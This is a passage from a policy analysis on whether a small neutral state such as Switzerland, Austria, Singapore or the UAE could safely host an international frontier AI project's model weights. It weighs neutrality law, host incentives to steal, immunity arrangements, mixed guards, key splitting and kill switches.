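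If an attack destroyed the data at the site, the project would need a copy of the weights elsewhere to continue, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

### When weakness invites theft

The argument for a small host relies on its weakness, but a weak host is also easier to steal from. Choosing a host with no use for the model doesn't help if someone who has a use for it can break in. In the earlier example, a thief who succeeded one time in four would pay an average of $20 billion for a copy worth $60 billion. If better security cut the success rate to one in 20, the average cost would rise to $100 billion, and a sensible thief wouldn't try.

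Patrons can apply pressure in a similar way. A host that refuses a request can lose imported electricity, American permission to buy chips, the American missiles it is waiting for, or warnings about spies from foreign intelligence services. Each possible loss adds to T, what a host stands to lose by refusing a patron.

A state can be weak in ways that restrain it as a host without being equally weak at protecting the site. Its gain from the model (U) would depend largely on how many chips and skilled developers it has outside the project. Good locks, honest guards and well-trained police don't raise U very much, so members could look for a state with a strong security service and few data centres. But level 5 also requires people who understand AI hardware and software in detail, and a country with enough of them to protect the model would have a head start in running it.

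### Could the members protect the site themselves?

The host wouldn't have to do everything itself. Members could pay for power stations, supply the chips, station their own guards inside the site, provide air-defence equipment and share intelligence about threats. Foreign donors paid for most of the uranium bank in Kazakhstan, and a frontier AI project would have a far larger budget. The United States could contribute the results of a programme like the one Nevo proposes, and neighbouring states could help monitor the airspace.

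Foreign guards would also make it harder for the host government to copy the weights secretly, because its own police would have no keys to the machine room. Its army could still surround the building and seize it.

The people guarding the weights would also have an opportunity to steal them. If the United States supplied most of the guards and security equipment, the other members would have to trust the Americans more than the host. Guards from several rival members could watch one another. A Chinese guard, for example, would have a strong reason to report an American who was copying files.

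Sharing intelligence would be harder. If the United States and China were both members, each would know the most about its own plans to steal from the site and would have no reason to reveal them. Each could warn the host about the other, but the host would struggle to tell a real warning from an attempt to get a rival's staff expelled. A warning about an outsider could expose an informer, so the larger intelligence services might share it with the host but hide it from other members. Those members would then suspect the host of taking sides.

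Swiss neutrality would also limit military help. According to the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Switzerland may train and exchange information with other states in peacetime, but it may not accept obligations or dependencies that would prevent it from staying neutral if a partner went to war. Air defence that worked only with a project member's crews and satellites might break this rule. That member's enemies could also treat its soldiers at the site as a military target, so the host might have to ask the soldiers to leave at the start of a war, when the site would need them most.

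## Which small states might both the United States and China accept?

A host that sent a member's soldiers home at the start of a war would be following the law of neutrality, but that member might still feel betrayed. The United States and China would each want to know beforehand how a host was likely to behave. Neither has said whether it would accept a joint AI project, or where. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Two months later an American official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

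The United States and China already meet on neutral ground. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and returned a year later to negotiate tariffs. But the next rounds of tariff talks were in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, so neutrality was evidently convenient rather than essential. Governments are also willing to hold two-day meetings in many places where they would not keep their most valuable files.

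### What neutrality law requires

The law of neutrality comes mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), a neutral state must stay out of wars, defend itself, treat the warring sides equally when exporting war material, supply no mercenaries and keep both sides from using its territory. These duties don't apply to civil wars or to military operations authorised by the UN. The ministry's factsheet *Neutralitätsrecht, Neutralitätspolitik & Neutralitätspraxis* (EDA, 2026) adds that they apply only once the fighting reaches a certain duration and intensity.

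Most of the rivalry between the United States and China therefore falls outside the law of neutrality, because tariffs, chip controls and spying are not a war. A host that secretly gave one side the model weights in peacetime would break its agreement with the project, but it might not break the law of neutrality. This is partly why experts could disagree about Crypto AG.

Peacetime conduct is mostly a matter of neutrality policy. The Swiss foreign ministry described this policy to Swissinfo as the measures a neutral state takes on its own initiative. These measures are meant to convince other countries that the state would stay neutral in a war. The Swiss government can change them as it sees fit because the constitution treats neutrality as a means to an end, as the ministry explains.

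It is unclear how neutrality rules from the telegraph era apply to a data centre. Under the fifth Hague Convention, a warring state may not set up a radio station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. But the neutral state does not have to stop either side from using ordinary telephone and telegraph lines, and any restriction it imposes must apply to both.

If the American military used the project's model to plan strikes on Chinese ships, China could compare the site to a military radio station, which the host would have to shut down. The United States could compare it to a telephone exchange, which the host could leave running. The American comparison would be more convincing if Chinese users had the same access to the model.

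A neutral host's duties also depend on who owns the model. EDA's *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026) explains that a neutral state may not give warring parties war material from its own army's stocks, but may let private companies sell it to them. Any restrictions on those sales must apply equally to both sides. A model owned by an international organisation is neither army stock nor a private product, so members would have to agree in advance what access each would keep if they went to war.

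### The Swiss vote on stricter neutrality

On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters decided whether to put a stricter form of neutrality in the constitution. The proposal, summarised in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, would have barred Switzerland from joining or cooperating with a military alliance unless it was under attack or about to be. It would also have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

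Swiss voters rejected the initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality, with 70.1% against in the final count, according to AFP's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that every canton voted no.

Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality". In his view, it let the government keep deciding on sanctions case by case and working with partners on security without joining an alliance. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concluded that voters saw neutrality as something a government could adapt, and that many doubted the motives of the initiative's backers. Moscow had praised the proposal, and some opponents called it pro-Russian.

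The Swiss People's Party, the country's largest, was the only party to support it. Its vice president, Céline Amaudruz, argued during the campaign that Switzerland needed "perpetual armed neutrality" to be credible in promoting peace and dialogue. Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026) reports that supporters also thought the country had moved too close to the EU and NATO. The newspaper Le Temps called the result a setback for Christoph Blocher, who as justice minister had proposed destroying the Tinner files.

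The initiative's defeat probably makes Switzerland easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. If it had passed, Switzerland could have imposed only UN sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan, which China can veto. The government remains free to join Western sanctions.

Switzerland has already done so against Russia, adopting most of the EU's sanctions since the invasion of Ukraine, and Moscow accuses it of abandoning neutrality. On 20 August 2026, Switzerland adopted the EU's twentieth package and lifted its own sanctions-related limits on arms exports to Ukraine, according to the law firm newsflash *Switzerland lifts sanctions on exports to Ukraine* (2026). Other Swiss rules still forbid delivering weapons directly to a country at war.

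People disagree about whether sanctions are compatible with neutrality. Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?* contrasts those who regard sanctions as a weapon of war with those who see them as a way to prevent war. Swissinfo also reports that some international lawyers argue the UN Charter overrides a neutral state's duty to treat both sides equally when one is the aggressor. China could take some reassurance from Switzerland's decision not to adopt the sanctions that the EU imposed on Chinese officials in 2021 over Xinjiang, but a war over Taiwan would put Switzerland under far more pressure.

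### Refusing American flights

The American and Israeli war against Iran tested Switzerland's willingness to refuse the United States. The government took two weeks to classify the fighting as a war, a step that brought neutrality law into force. Marjanović (2026) reports in *After two weeks?* that the Social Democrats criticised the delay and two parties on the right defended it.

On 14 March the Swiss government announced that it had refused two requests for American aircraft to cross the country and allowed three (Reuters, *Swiss reject two flyover requests from U.S. for flights related to Iran*, 2026). It allowed one maintenance flight and two flights by transport aircraft (Swissinfo, *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war*). Between 5 and 23 March the aviation office received 11 American requests, of which it approved four and the United States withdrew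 one (Swissinfo, *Neutral Switzerland denies airspace for US military flights to Iran*). The office also refused a request from the United Arab Emirates.

Switzerland also stopped issuing new licences to export war materiel to the United States. But it let companies keep using existing licences because it judged those goods irrelevant to the war for the time being, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Iran conflict* (2026). Officials from three ministries would keep reviewing these exports, along with "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. If Switzerland treated AI models as dual-use goods, access to them in a war would depend on this kind of review rather than an automatic ban.

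Switzerland had reasons to avoid annoying Washington. On 6 March it had decided to continue trade talks with the United States, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Negotiations on a trade agreement between Switzerland and the USA to continue* (2026). It was also waiting for American fighter jets and Patriot missiles, which the Council's *Early warning of threats* (2026) describes as important for Swiss air defence.

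The refusals apparently did not make Geneva unacceptable to the Americans. In June, Swissinfo's *Geneva to host signing of Iran-US peace treaty* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran were set to sign a peace treaty there. But American aircraft could fly around Switzerland. A refusal to hand over model weights would harm the United States much more, and the request would be secret.

Switzerland could also refuse the new arms licences without much argument because its War Materiel Act barred new exports to any country at war, even of goods irrelevant to the fighting. Neutrality law is less strict. In a purely naval war, for example, it would let a neutral country export equipment for ground troops.

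Swiss voters relaxed the rule on 29 November 2026, with 54.3% in favour (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). The government will be able to approve arms exports to 36 partner states, including the United States but not China, even when those states are at war. Such exports must fit Switzerland's foreign and security interests (Keaten, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*, 2026). International law still requires Switzerland to treat warring states equally, so in a war between the United States and China it could not simply approve sales to the United States and refuse equivalent ones to China.

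President Guy Parmelin welcomed the room for manoeuvre that the change gives the government, but it can be a disadvantage for a host under pressure. A minister who may grant a request in the national interest has to explain why this one doesn't qualify, whereas a minister with no power to grant it can say so and end the discussion.

### Austria's commitments to the European Union

Austria accepted neutrality as one of the conditions of its independence. In April 1955 its leaders promised Moscow that Austria would adopt Swiss-style neutrality. On 26 October, after the occupying troops had left, its parliament passed a constitutional law that declared permanent neutrality and ruled out military alliances and foreign bases. Two-thirds of parliament could change the law, but Austria formally notified other governments of it, and they would object to a change.

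Austria joined the EU in 1995, after amending its constitution to allow it to take part in the common foreign policy. It has to apply EU sanctions, whereas Switzerland can choose whether to adopt them. Austria can veto sanctions, because they need unanimity, but it would find it difficult to block a package that every other member wanted. China would therefore have to consider its relations with the whole EU before accepting Vienna.

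Austria also closed its airspace to NATO aircraft during the Kosovo war in 1999 and to American military aircraft bound for the Iraq war in 2003. The United States and China both know Vienna well as a place for sensitive negotiations. Both were parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was concluded there.

Austria's modest AI sector is an advantage by the standard of marginal gain. The country has good researchers and an EU-backed "AI factory" that helps companies use a supercomputer, but no serious prospect of building a frontier model. Until it bought or rented more chips, Austria could do less with a stolen copy of the project's model than Switzerland could with its Alps supercomputer.

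### Singapore and its two partners

Singapore has no neutrality law and has not promised to stay out of all wars. It has let American forces use its air and naval bases since 1990, under an agreement that now runs until 2035. If the United States and China went to war, Singapore would have to stop this access to be neutral, which would anger Washington.

Singapore also has close ties with China, its largest trading partner in goods, and the two countries' armed forces train together. But Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022 without waiting for the UN, so Beijing can't assume that trade would keep it from speaking out. Singapore also has a strong record as a meeting place. The presidents of China and Taiwan met there in 2015, and Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. In 2025 it brought together researchers from both the United States and China to agree on priorities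 for AI safety research.

Singapore's AI ambitions are larger than Austria's. Its national programme adapts foreign models to Southeast Asian languages, and in 2025 it chose Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, as a base after earlier using American ones. This experience would help Singapore run the joint project's model, but it also makes Singapore a riskier place to keep the weights, because it would be better able to use them for its own purposes.

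The US government also worries about chips leaking to China. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The US licence requirement of November 2026 reflects the same worry.

### The Emirates' AI campus

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in hosting large-scale foreign AI, but it has no commitment to neutrality. American forces operate from Al Dhafra air base, near Abu Dhabi, and in 2024 the United States named the country a "major defense partner". The Emirates joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, the same year. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, had already helped build the Emirates' mobile networks.

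For a time G42, the leading Emirati AI company, worked with both American and Chinese suppliers. American officials feared that American technology would reach China through the company. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi followed in May 2025. G42 was to build it, while American companies would run the data centres and sell computing power from them. The first large section, Stargate UAE, was to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and serve OpenAI. In return for access to chips, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with US rules, prevent the diversion of American technology and invest in data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised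 G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements.

To keep its technology safe in the Emirates, the United States put its own companies in charge of the machines, limited the number of chips and made the host choose between suppliers, rather than relying on the country's small size. These conditions make the campus more acceptable to Washington and much less acceptable to Beijing. They did not protect American data centres in the Emirates from Iranian drones.

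The United Arab Emirates has experience as a host, since the International Renewable Energy Agency has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. But it would also gain a lot from a stolen model. It has had a minister for AI since 2017, its public institutes publish their own large models, and it has plenty of money. If the campus goes ahead, it will also have more chips than any other small state. By the marginal gain argument, members should therefore worry about it more than any other industrial state, despite its small population.

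### CERN's break with Russia

A neutral site does not guarantee that rivals will stay in the same project. Soviet physicists began working with CERN in the 1960s and continued through the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Russia never became a member, but it later had observer status and its institutes helped build experiments for the Large Hadron Collider.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and decided to let their cooperation agreement lapse. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 researchers with Russian affiliations lost access, though Russians who worked for institutes outside Russia could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because the institute is an international organisation.

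Swiss neutrality had little effect on who could take part in CERN, because the council decides that and Switzerland was only one of its 23 members. Similarly, if the other members of an AI project voted to exclude China, the host could promise to let Chinese staff into the country but could not give them a place in the project.

Exclusion would also hurt a member more than it hurt the Russian institutes at CERN. Those institutes lost access to machines they had helped build, but they can still read the published results. A member excluded from an AI project would lose access to a secret model it had helped pay for, while its rivals kept the model. China might therefore care more about the voting rules than about whether the site was in Switzerland or Austria.

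### Can a host be neutral with American chips?

Ibrahim (2026), in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, asks whether a country that depends on foreign AI and cloud services can still be neutral. Legally it can, because no Hague rule requires neutral countries to make their own computers, and they have always bought weapons and fuel from great powers.

The Swiss government's own standard is stricter in one respect, because it rules out security ties that would prevent the country from staying neutral later. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs calls this the "anticipatory effect" of neutrality. The rule covers security cooperation, not purchases, but it would also be a sensible way to test an AI host, by asking whether the site could still serve both sides on the first day of a war between the United States and China.

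A site that rented its computing from an American cloud company would probably fail, because the company could cut off Chinese users or the whole project within minutes. In 2025 AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. Even with a good headquarters agreement, an international body in a small country can evidently still depend on a foreign company that must obey its own government.

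A site that owned its chips would do better, because the chips would keep working after a dispute began. But the United States would still require the host to limit its service to Chinese companies, so the host would be treating the two countries unequally in peacetime.

The duty of equal treatment arguably covers only the host's own restrictions, and only in wartime, but that would be unlikely to reassure China. If China made equal access a condition of joining, none of the four candidates could promise it without American consent. The United States could consent in the project's founding treaty, but it would give up part of its lead by doing so.

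Switzerland also has AI ambitions. It has a high density of AI researchers and companies, according to Zhang's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (2026). It will host the global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The summit will give some indication of whether both powers still want to use Switzerland as common ground. At the 2025 summit in Paris, China signed the final declaration but the United States did not.

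Switzerland still seems the most likely of the four to satisfy both governments, because it has publicly refused American requests and can set its own China policy. Austria would be a reasonable alternative if members worried more about the host using the model than about the host's obligations to the EU. Singapore and the Emirates would each need to loosen their military ties to the United States before China could regard them as neutral.

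| | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal status** | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral since 1955; in the EU | No neutrality law | No neutrality law |
| **Ties to the United States** | Trade, chips, jets and missiles | Trade and chips, partly through the EU | Use of air and naval bases | Air base; chips with conditions |
| **Ties to China** | Free trade; free to choose its sanctions | Follows EU trade policy and sanctions | Largest goods trading partner | BRICS; G42 gave up Chinese ties |
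| **Record as host** | CERN, UN bodies, US–China talks | IAEA, OPEC, Iran nuclear talks | Summits between rivals | Renewable energy agency |
| **Its own AI** | Strong research, Alps | Modest | Ambitious, adapts foreign models | Very ambitious, 5 GW campus planned |

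## Which arrangements would make a small host safer?

The weights might be unsafe in Switzerland even if it satisfied both Washington and Beijing. In the terms used earlier, a host gives in when U + P + T > qL. An arrangement can make the host safer by lowering its own gain (U), a patron's payment (P) or a patron's threat (T), or by raising the chance of exposure (q) or the loss that follows (L).

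In the invented example, the small host could sell a copy of the weights for $540 billion and lose at most $400 billion, so surveillance alone could not deter it, even if exposure were certain. When the project's lead was short, a copy was worth only $60 billion, and a 15% chance of exposure was enough to remove the profit. A project that is far ahead therefore has to keep usable weights out of the host's reach.

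### Immunity and international territory

Most international bodies begin with a headquarters agreement. The IAEA's 1957 agreement with Austria makes the agency's site "inviolable" and puts it under the agency's control. Austrian officials may enter to carry out their duties only with the Director General's consent. Austrian law still applies inside, but the agency can issue regulations that override it, and a disputed regulation stays in force until the two sides settle the matter. The agency may also run "research and other technical facilities of any type", so similar wording could cover a data centre.

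These rules raise L, as the treaty protecting the Bank for International Settlements did, but they leave the host in control of everything around the site. Austrian police guard the boundary, and Austrian authorities have to ensure that the agency gets electricity and water. In a shortage, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. That promise is easy to keep for an office building, but a Swiss government facing blackouts might break it for a site that used a sixth of the country's electricity.

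Immunity does much less to prevent covert copying. It keeps the host's police away from the machines, but those police might otherwise catch a spy working for another member.

In 2007 Germany proposed a stronger version for uranium enrichment, reproduced in the IAEA's *Multilatéralisation du cycle du combustible nucléaire* (2007). A host country would cede administrative and sovereign rights over land to the IAEA, and interested states or companies would build a commercial plant there. World Nuclear News' *German multilateral enrichment project up for discussion* (2008) called the site "neutral territory", meaning land under international control, whether or not the host state was neutral. According to Germany's *To Ensure Access to Nuclear Fuel Supply and Enrichment Services* (2008), the aim was to protect the plant from interference "by the host state or others".

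Germany's criteria for a host came close to the small-host argument. The country had to be politically stable and could not already enrich uranium. Glaser (2009) explains in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that it would also be outside the group of states behind the plant. But Germany said it excluded countries with enrichment plants to diversify the world's suppliers. It did not argue that a host without such plants would be less able to exploit the new one.

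The idea of international territory weakened over the next 17 months. By May 2008 the host would cede only "certain" sovereign rights, according to the IAEA's *Assurer l'accès au combustible nucléaire et à des services d'enrichissement* (2008). That September, Germany compared the arrangement to an ordinary headquarters agreement. The host's law would generally apply, and the host could tax companies on the site, according to the IAEA's *Projet de sanctuaire multilatéral d'enrichissement (MESP)* (2008). The agency lacked the capacity to issue every licence the plant needed, so it might delegate some licensing to the host, but it would keep daily supervision for itself to prevent undue influence.

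Glaser points out that nothing would stop a host from nationalising a multinational plant on its territory. Redrawing the border to exclude the site would make seizing it more embarrassing, which raises L, but the host's territory would still surround the site.

The "black box" in the German plan, a plant core that only the technology's supplier could open and maintain, would be more useful for AI. A host that seized the building would have centrifuges it could not repair, so U would be lower. The equivalent in a data centre would be sealed hardware that runs the model without revealing its weights. If the seal held, the host could not copy the weights, and both U and P would fall. But members would have to trust the supplier instead of the host, and the supplier of the most advanced chips would almost certainly be American.

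The German plan also shows how immunity can allow leaks. Couriers would carry sensitive information in bags, modelled on diplomatic bags, that nobody could open or search. At an AI site, such a bag could contain a disk with a model's complete weights, and the host's customs officers would have to let it through.

The German plant was never built. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an assessment by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that a host might be hard to find. Glaser called this a "chicken-or-egg" problem, because the host, owners, supplier and IAEA all depended on one another and none could easily take the lead.

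### Guards and mixed staff

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan of March 1946 for the international control of atomic energy, said that a United Nations guard at a plant might be desirable but "could be little more than a token" against the host's army.

Guards at an AI site could achieve more, because they would only need to delay the host until somebody erased the weights. If the project stored the weights in encrypted form, erasing the key would make them unusable within seconds. A host that seized the site would then get the chips but not the model, which lowers U. The project would need a backup in another country to continue after the erasure.

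Mixed staff would also make a covert copy riskier by raising q. Suppose the host needed help from two employees of different nationalities to reach the weights, and each had a 50% chance of reporting the approach. At least one would report it 75% of the time. If the members traced a fifth of the remaining cases in other ways, q would rise from 20% to 80%.

The small host's expected loss would then rise from $80 billion to $320 billion. It would no longer sell a copy worth $300 billion, but it would still sell one worth $540 billion. The calculation also assumes that the two employees decide independently. If both came from countries that wanted their own copy, both might stay silent.

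### What a guarantee was worth to Belgium

Great powers could promise to defend the host, as they once did for Belgium. In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's permanent neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a separate treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded, and both armies stayed out.

On 4 August 1914 Germany, which had inherited Prussia's obligation to uphold Belgian neutrality, invaded Belgium because its plan for attacking France ran through the country. Britain kept its promise and declared war the same day, but the German army occupied most of Belgium for the next four years.

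Luxembourg had a weaker guarantee than Belgium. The powers had promised in 1867 to protect its neutrality collectively, and British ministers took this to mean that no power had to act alone. Germany occupied Luxembourg two days before it invaded Belgium, and Britain did not go to war over the occupation. Guarantors of an AI host would have to say what each would do if the others did nothing.

A good guarantee lowers T, because a host that can rely on one power's protection can more easily refuse another's demands. It also makes invasion less attractive. But a guarantee is least reliable when the guarantor wants the asset. The United States and China would be the most useful guarantors of an AI host, and also the most obvious buyers of a copy. A guarantor could also raise T by threatening to withdraw its protection unless the host handed over the weights.

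Guarantees offer almost no protection against secret copying of the model's weights. Britain knew at once that Germany had invaded Belgium in 1914, but guarantors would have no clear moment to act if the weights were copied secretly. Even after an open seizure, a rescue that took four years, as Belgium's did, would come far too late, because whoever took the model could have been running it throughout.

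The members could also use a different kind of deterrent, modelled on Britain's treaties of 1870. They could agree that if one great power seized the site, its rival would receive the backup copy. A seizure would then no longer bring exclusive control, so U would be lower. But the rival might try to provoke a seizure.

### Inspectors in one country, weights in others

A neutral state could host the project's governing board or inspectors while the weights and chips stayed elsewhere. How much this would help depends on whether the states are building a joint laboratory or only inspecting other developers.

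An inspection body would be easier to start than a joint laboratory, which would have to compete with the leading companies or get governments to restrict them. The inspection body would check whether companies and governments were keeping to agreed limits, such as a maximum size for training runs. It would not have to match the leading companies' spending or persuade them to merge. It would also leave the existing weights where they were, so thieves would not have a new collection to steal.

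The main argument for a joint laboratory is that inspectors can miss things. The 1946 plan, as Glaser quotes it, concluded that inspection alone could not be an effective safeguard if governments ran their own dangerous plants, because rivalry would put too much pressure on any system of policing. Iraq later gave this view some support, because the scale of its secret nuclear weapons programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

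AI inspectors would have an advantage in looking for training runs, because a site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. A stolen copy of the model running on a few dozen chips would be much harder to detect.

Inspectors would also depend on the developers. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that a CERN-like body for AI safety research would rely on companies for information without frontier models of its own. Inspectors might even need a copy of a model to test it. If they took that copy back to Geneva, the neutral host would be holding the weights after all, so they should do such tests on the developer's premises.

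Basing an inspection body in a neutral state would help because rivals would be less likely to suspect the inspectors of working for the host. According to Chatham House, CERN's immunities and direct government funding help protect it from political pressure. The inspectors' files would still interest a patron, since they might reveal where a rival's chips were or which safeguards had failed a test. But the files would be worth much less than a working model. If a buyer would pay $5 billion for them, the small host's expected loss of $80 billion would easily deter a sale.

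A joint laboratory would gain less from basing its board in a neutral state. The members would have somewhere acceptable to meet and settle disputes, but if the United States took over the clusters on its own territory, a board in Geneva could only protest. The board would have real influence only if the neutral state also held something the clusters needed.

### One share of the key

The project could keep the encrypted weights in one file and divide only the key, which is a short number. MacAskill's Forethought note instead proposes dividing the encrypted weights themselves.

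Secret sharing can split a secret number among several people so that any two can recover it together, but no one learns anything about it alone. The project draws a straight line that starts at a height equal to the secret, then gives each person a different point further along it. Any two people can use their points to redraw the line and find where it starts. Someone with only one point can't narrow down the secret, because lines starting at every possible height pass through that point.

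If the project needs six people, it uses a more complicated curve:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and the project chooses the other five numbers at random. Any six points on the curve determine it, but five leave every value of s possible. Computers use a version of this with whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock.

Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders would have to agree. The United States and its four closest intelligence partners would need only one more founder. If a neutral state became a tenth shareholder, seven would have to agree, and those five would need two more. In either case, any four shareholders could block a decision.

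A share of the key suits a small neutral state better than a complete copy. The state can't use one share alone, so U is close to zero. P is also low at first, because a buyer would need six other shares. But a buyer that already had those six might pay almost as much for the seventh as for the whole model. A buyer could also bypass the state by getting seven shares from the other nine holders.

The members could make the neutral state's share compulsory for unlocking the model. This would give the state a veto, but also give every patron a reason to put pressure on it. An enemy could then lock the model by destroying the share or occupying the country.

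Dividing the key among the members protects stored weights against seizure and covert copying. It is less useful once the members have unlocked the model, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run it and the operator might read them from memory. Only sealed hardware could prevent this. Weights are even harder to protect during training, because they change constantly and researchers need to examine them.

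Kill switches would guard against an open seizure. The leaders of every founding state could use them to shut down the data centres, so a host that took over its site might get only idle machines. The switches would lower U, but they could not stop a covert copy from running on somebody else's chips.

Founders with access to a shutdown switch could also stop the project by mistake or for political reasons. If any one of nine founders could use the switch alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of misusing it, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring two founders to agree would cut this to about 1%, if each founder's misuse were independent of the others'.

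### Spreading the plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* took nearly the opposite approach to the small-host argument, proposing that an international authority spread its nuclear plants among nations to maintain a "strategic balance". The authority would choose the countries mainly on security grounds, and each country could choose a site within its borders to suit its own economy.

The purpose was to protect the other nations if the authority collapsed or a host suddenly seized a plant. A seizure would give the host little advantage, since its rivals would have similar plants on their own territory, and it would also be an obvious warning. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report estimated that a country would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war, which would give the others time to prepare. It also called for the authority to keep stocks small and, where possible,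 in forms unsuitable for bombs.

In terms of the inequality, this lowers U by reducing the marginal gain, since everyone else has a plant too.

Chips could be spread in the same way, but weights are more difficult. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* distinguished physical facilities, which the authority could balance between countries, from knowledge, which the report expected to become widely known. A weights file is more like knowledge. If every site held a complete copy, no member would gain much from copying it for its own use, but outsiders would have more places to get it. If five hosts each had an independent 5% chance per year of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 23%.

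The warning time would also be much shorter. A host that seized a site with decrypted weights could use the model the same day, so the other members would need to have working copies beforehand, because they would not have a year to build them.

MacAskill's plan spreads the chips too, but with half the computing power in the United States, the other eight founders would have only about 6% each on average. An American seizure would therefore leave them far behind, which is why the kill switches and divided weights matter so much. The 1946 plan would have had a similar imbalance in its early years, because the American plants would have kept running while the authority built others abroad. The plan reassured Washington that if it broke down during this period, the United States would be "in a favorable position".

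### The best combination and its price

A small neutral state would probably be safest hosting the board and the inspectors and holding one share of the key. The members would spread the chips among several larger countries, run finished models on sealed hardware, post guards from rival states and require two founders to agree before using a kill switch. This preserves the sound part of the argument for a small host, because the neutral state would hold only things of little use to it, and the project would no longer rely on the host's weakness to protect a complete copy of the model.

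The biggest remaining weakness is the training site, where the local government might copy the weights before the project encrypts them. If the site were in the United States and the project moved far ahead of American companies, the members would want to train the next model elsewhere, but building another gigawatt site could take years.

These arrangements would be slow to negotiate, judging by the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative offered money for the bank in September 2006, on condition that the IAEA act by 2008. Zoryana Vovchok, in a later UNIDIR volume, reports that the donor extended the deadline three times because the agency's board could not agree. After the board approved the bank, the host agreement took another four years and eight months. If the computing power used in frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would grow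 about 1,800-fold in that time.

The project would also run more slowly. Seven governments would have to agree each time it unlocked a new model, and inspectors and guards would need access to every site. MacAskill already lists bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project because it could put the project behind competitors, and he notes that involving more actors could make security harder.

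The United States would have to let foreign governments switch off data centres on its soil. MacAskill offers the country a majority of the votes partly to make such limits acceptable, and a neutral key-holder would be one more limit. The founders could add the neutral state later, because his draft treaty is interim. They would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But once AGI existed, the United States would have much less reason to accept new limits on its power.

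China might not find the arrangement fair either. MacAskill would invite it to join as a non-founding member without a share of the key, and a share held in Geneva would not make up for that. The 1946 plan had a similar weakness. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

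Governments eventually created the IAEA, which had far less power than the authority proposed in 1946. An AI inspectorate in Geneva or Vienna would likewise be the easiest part of the combination to agree on, and it could start work before the members decided who would hold the keys.
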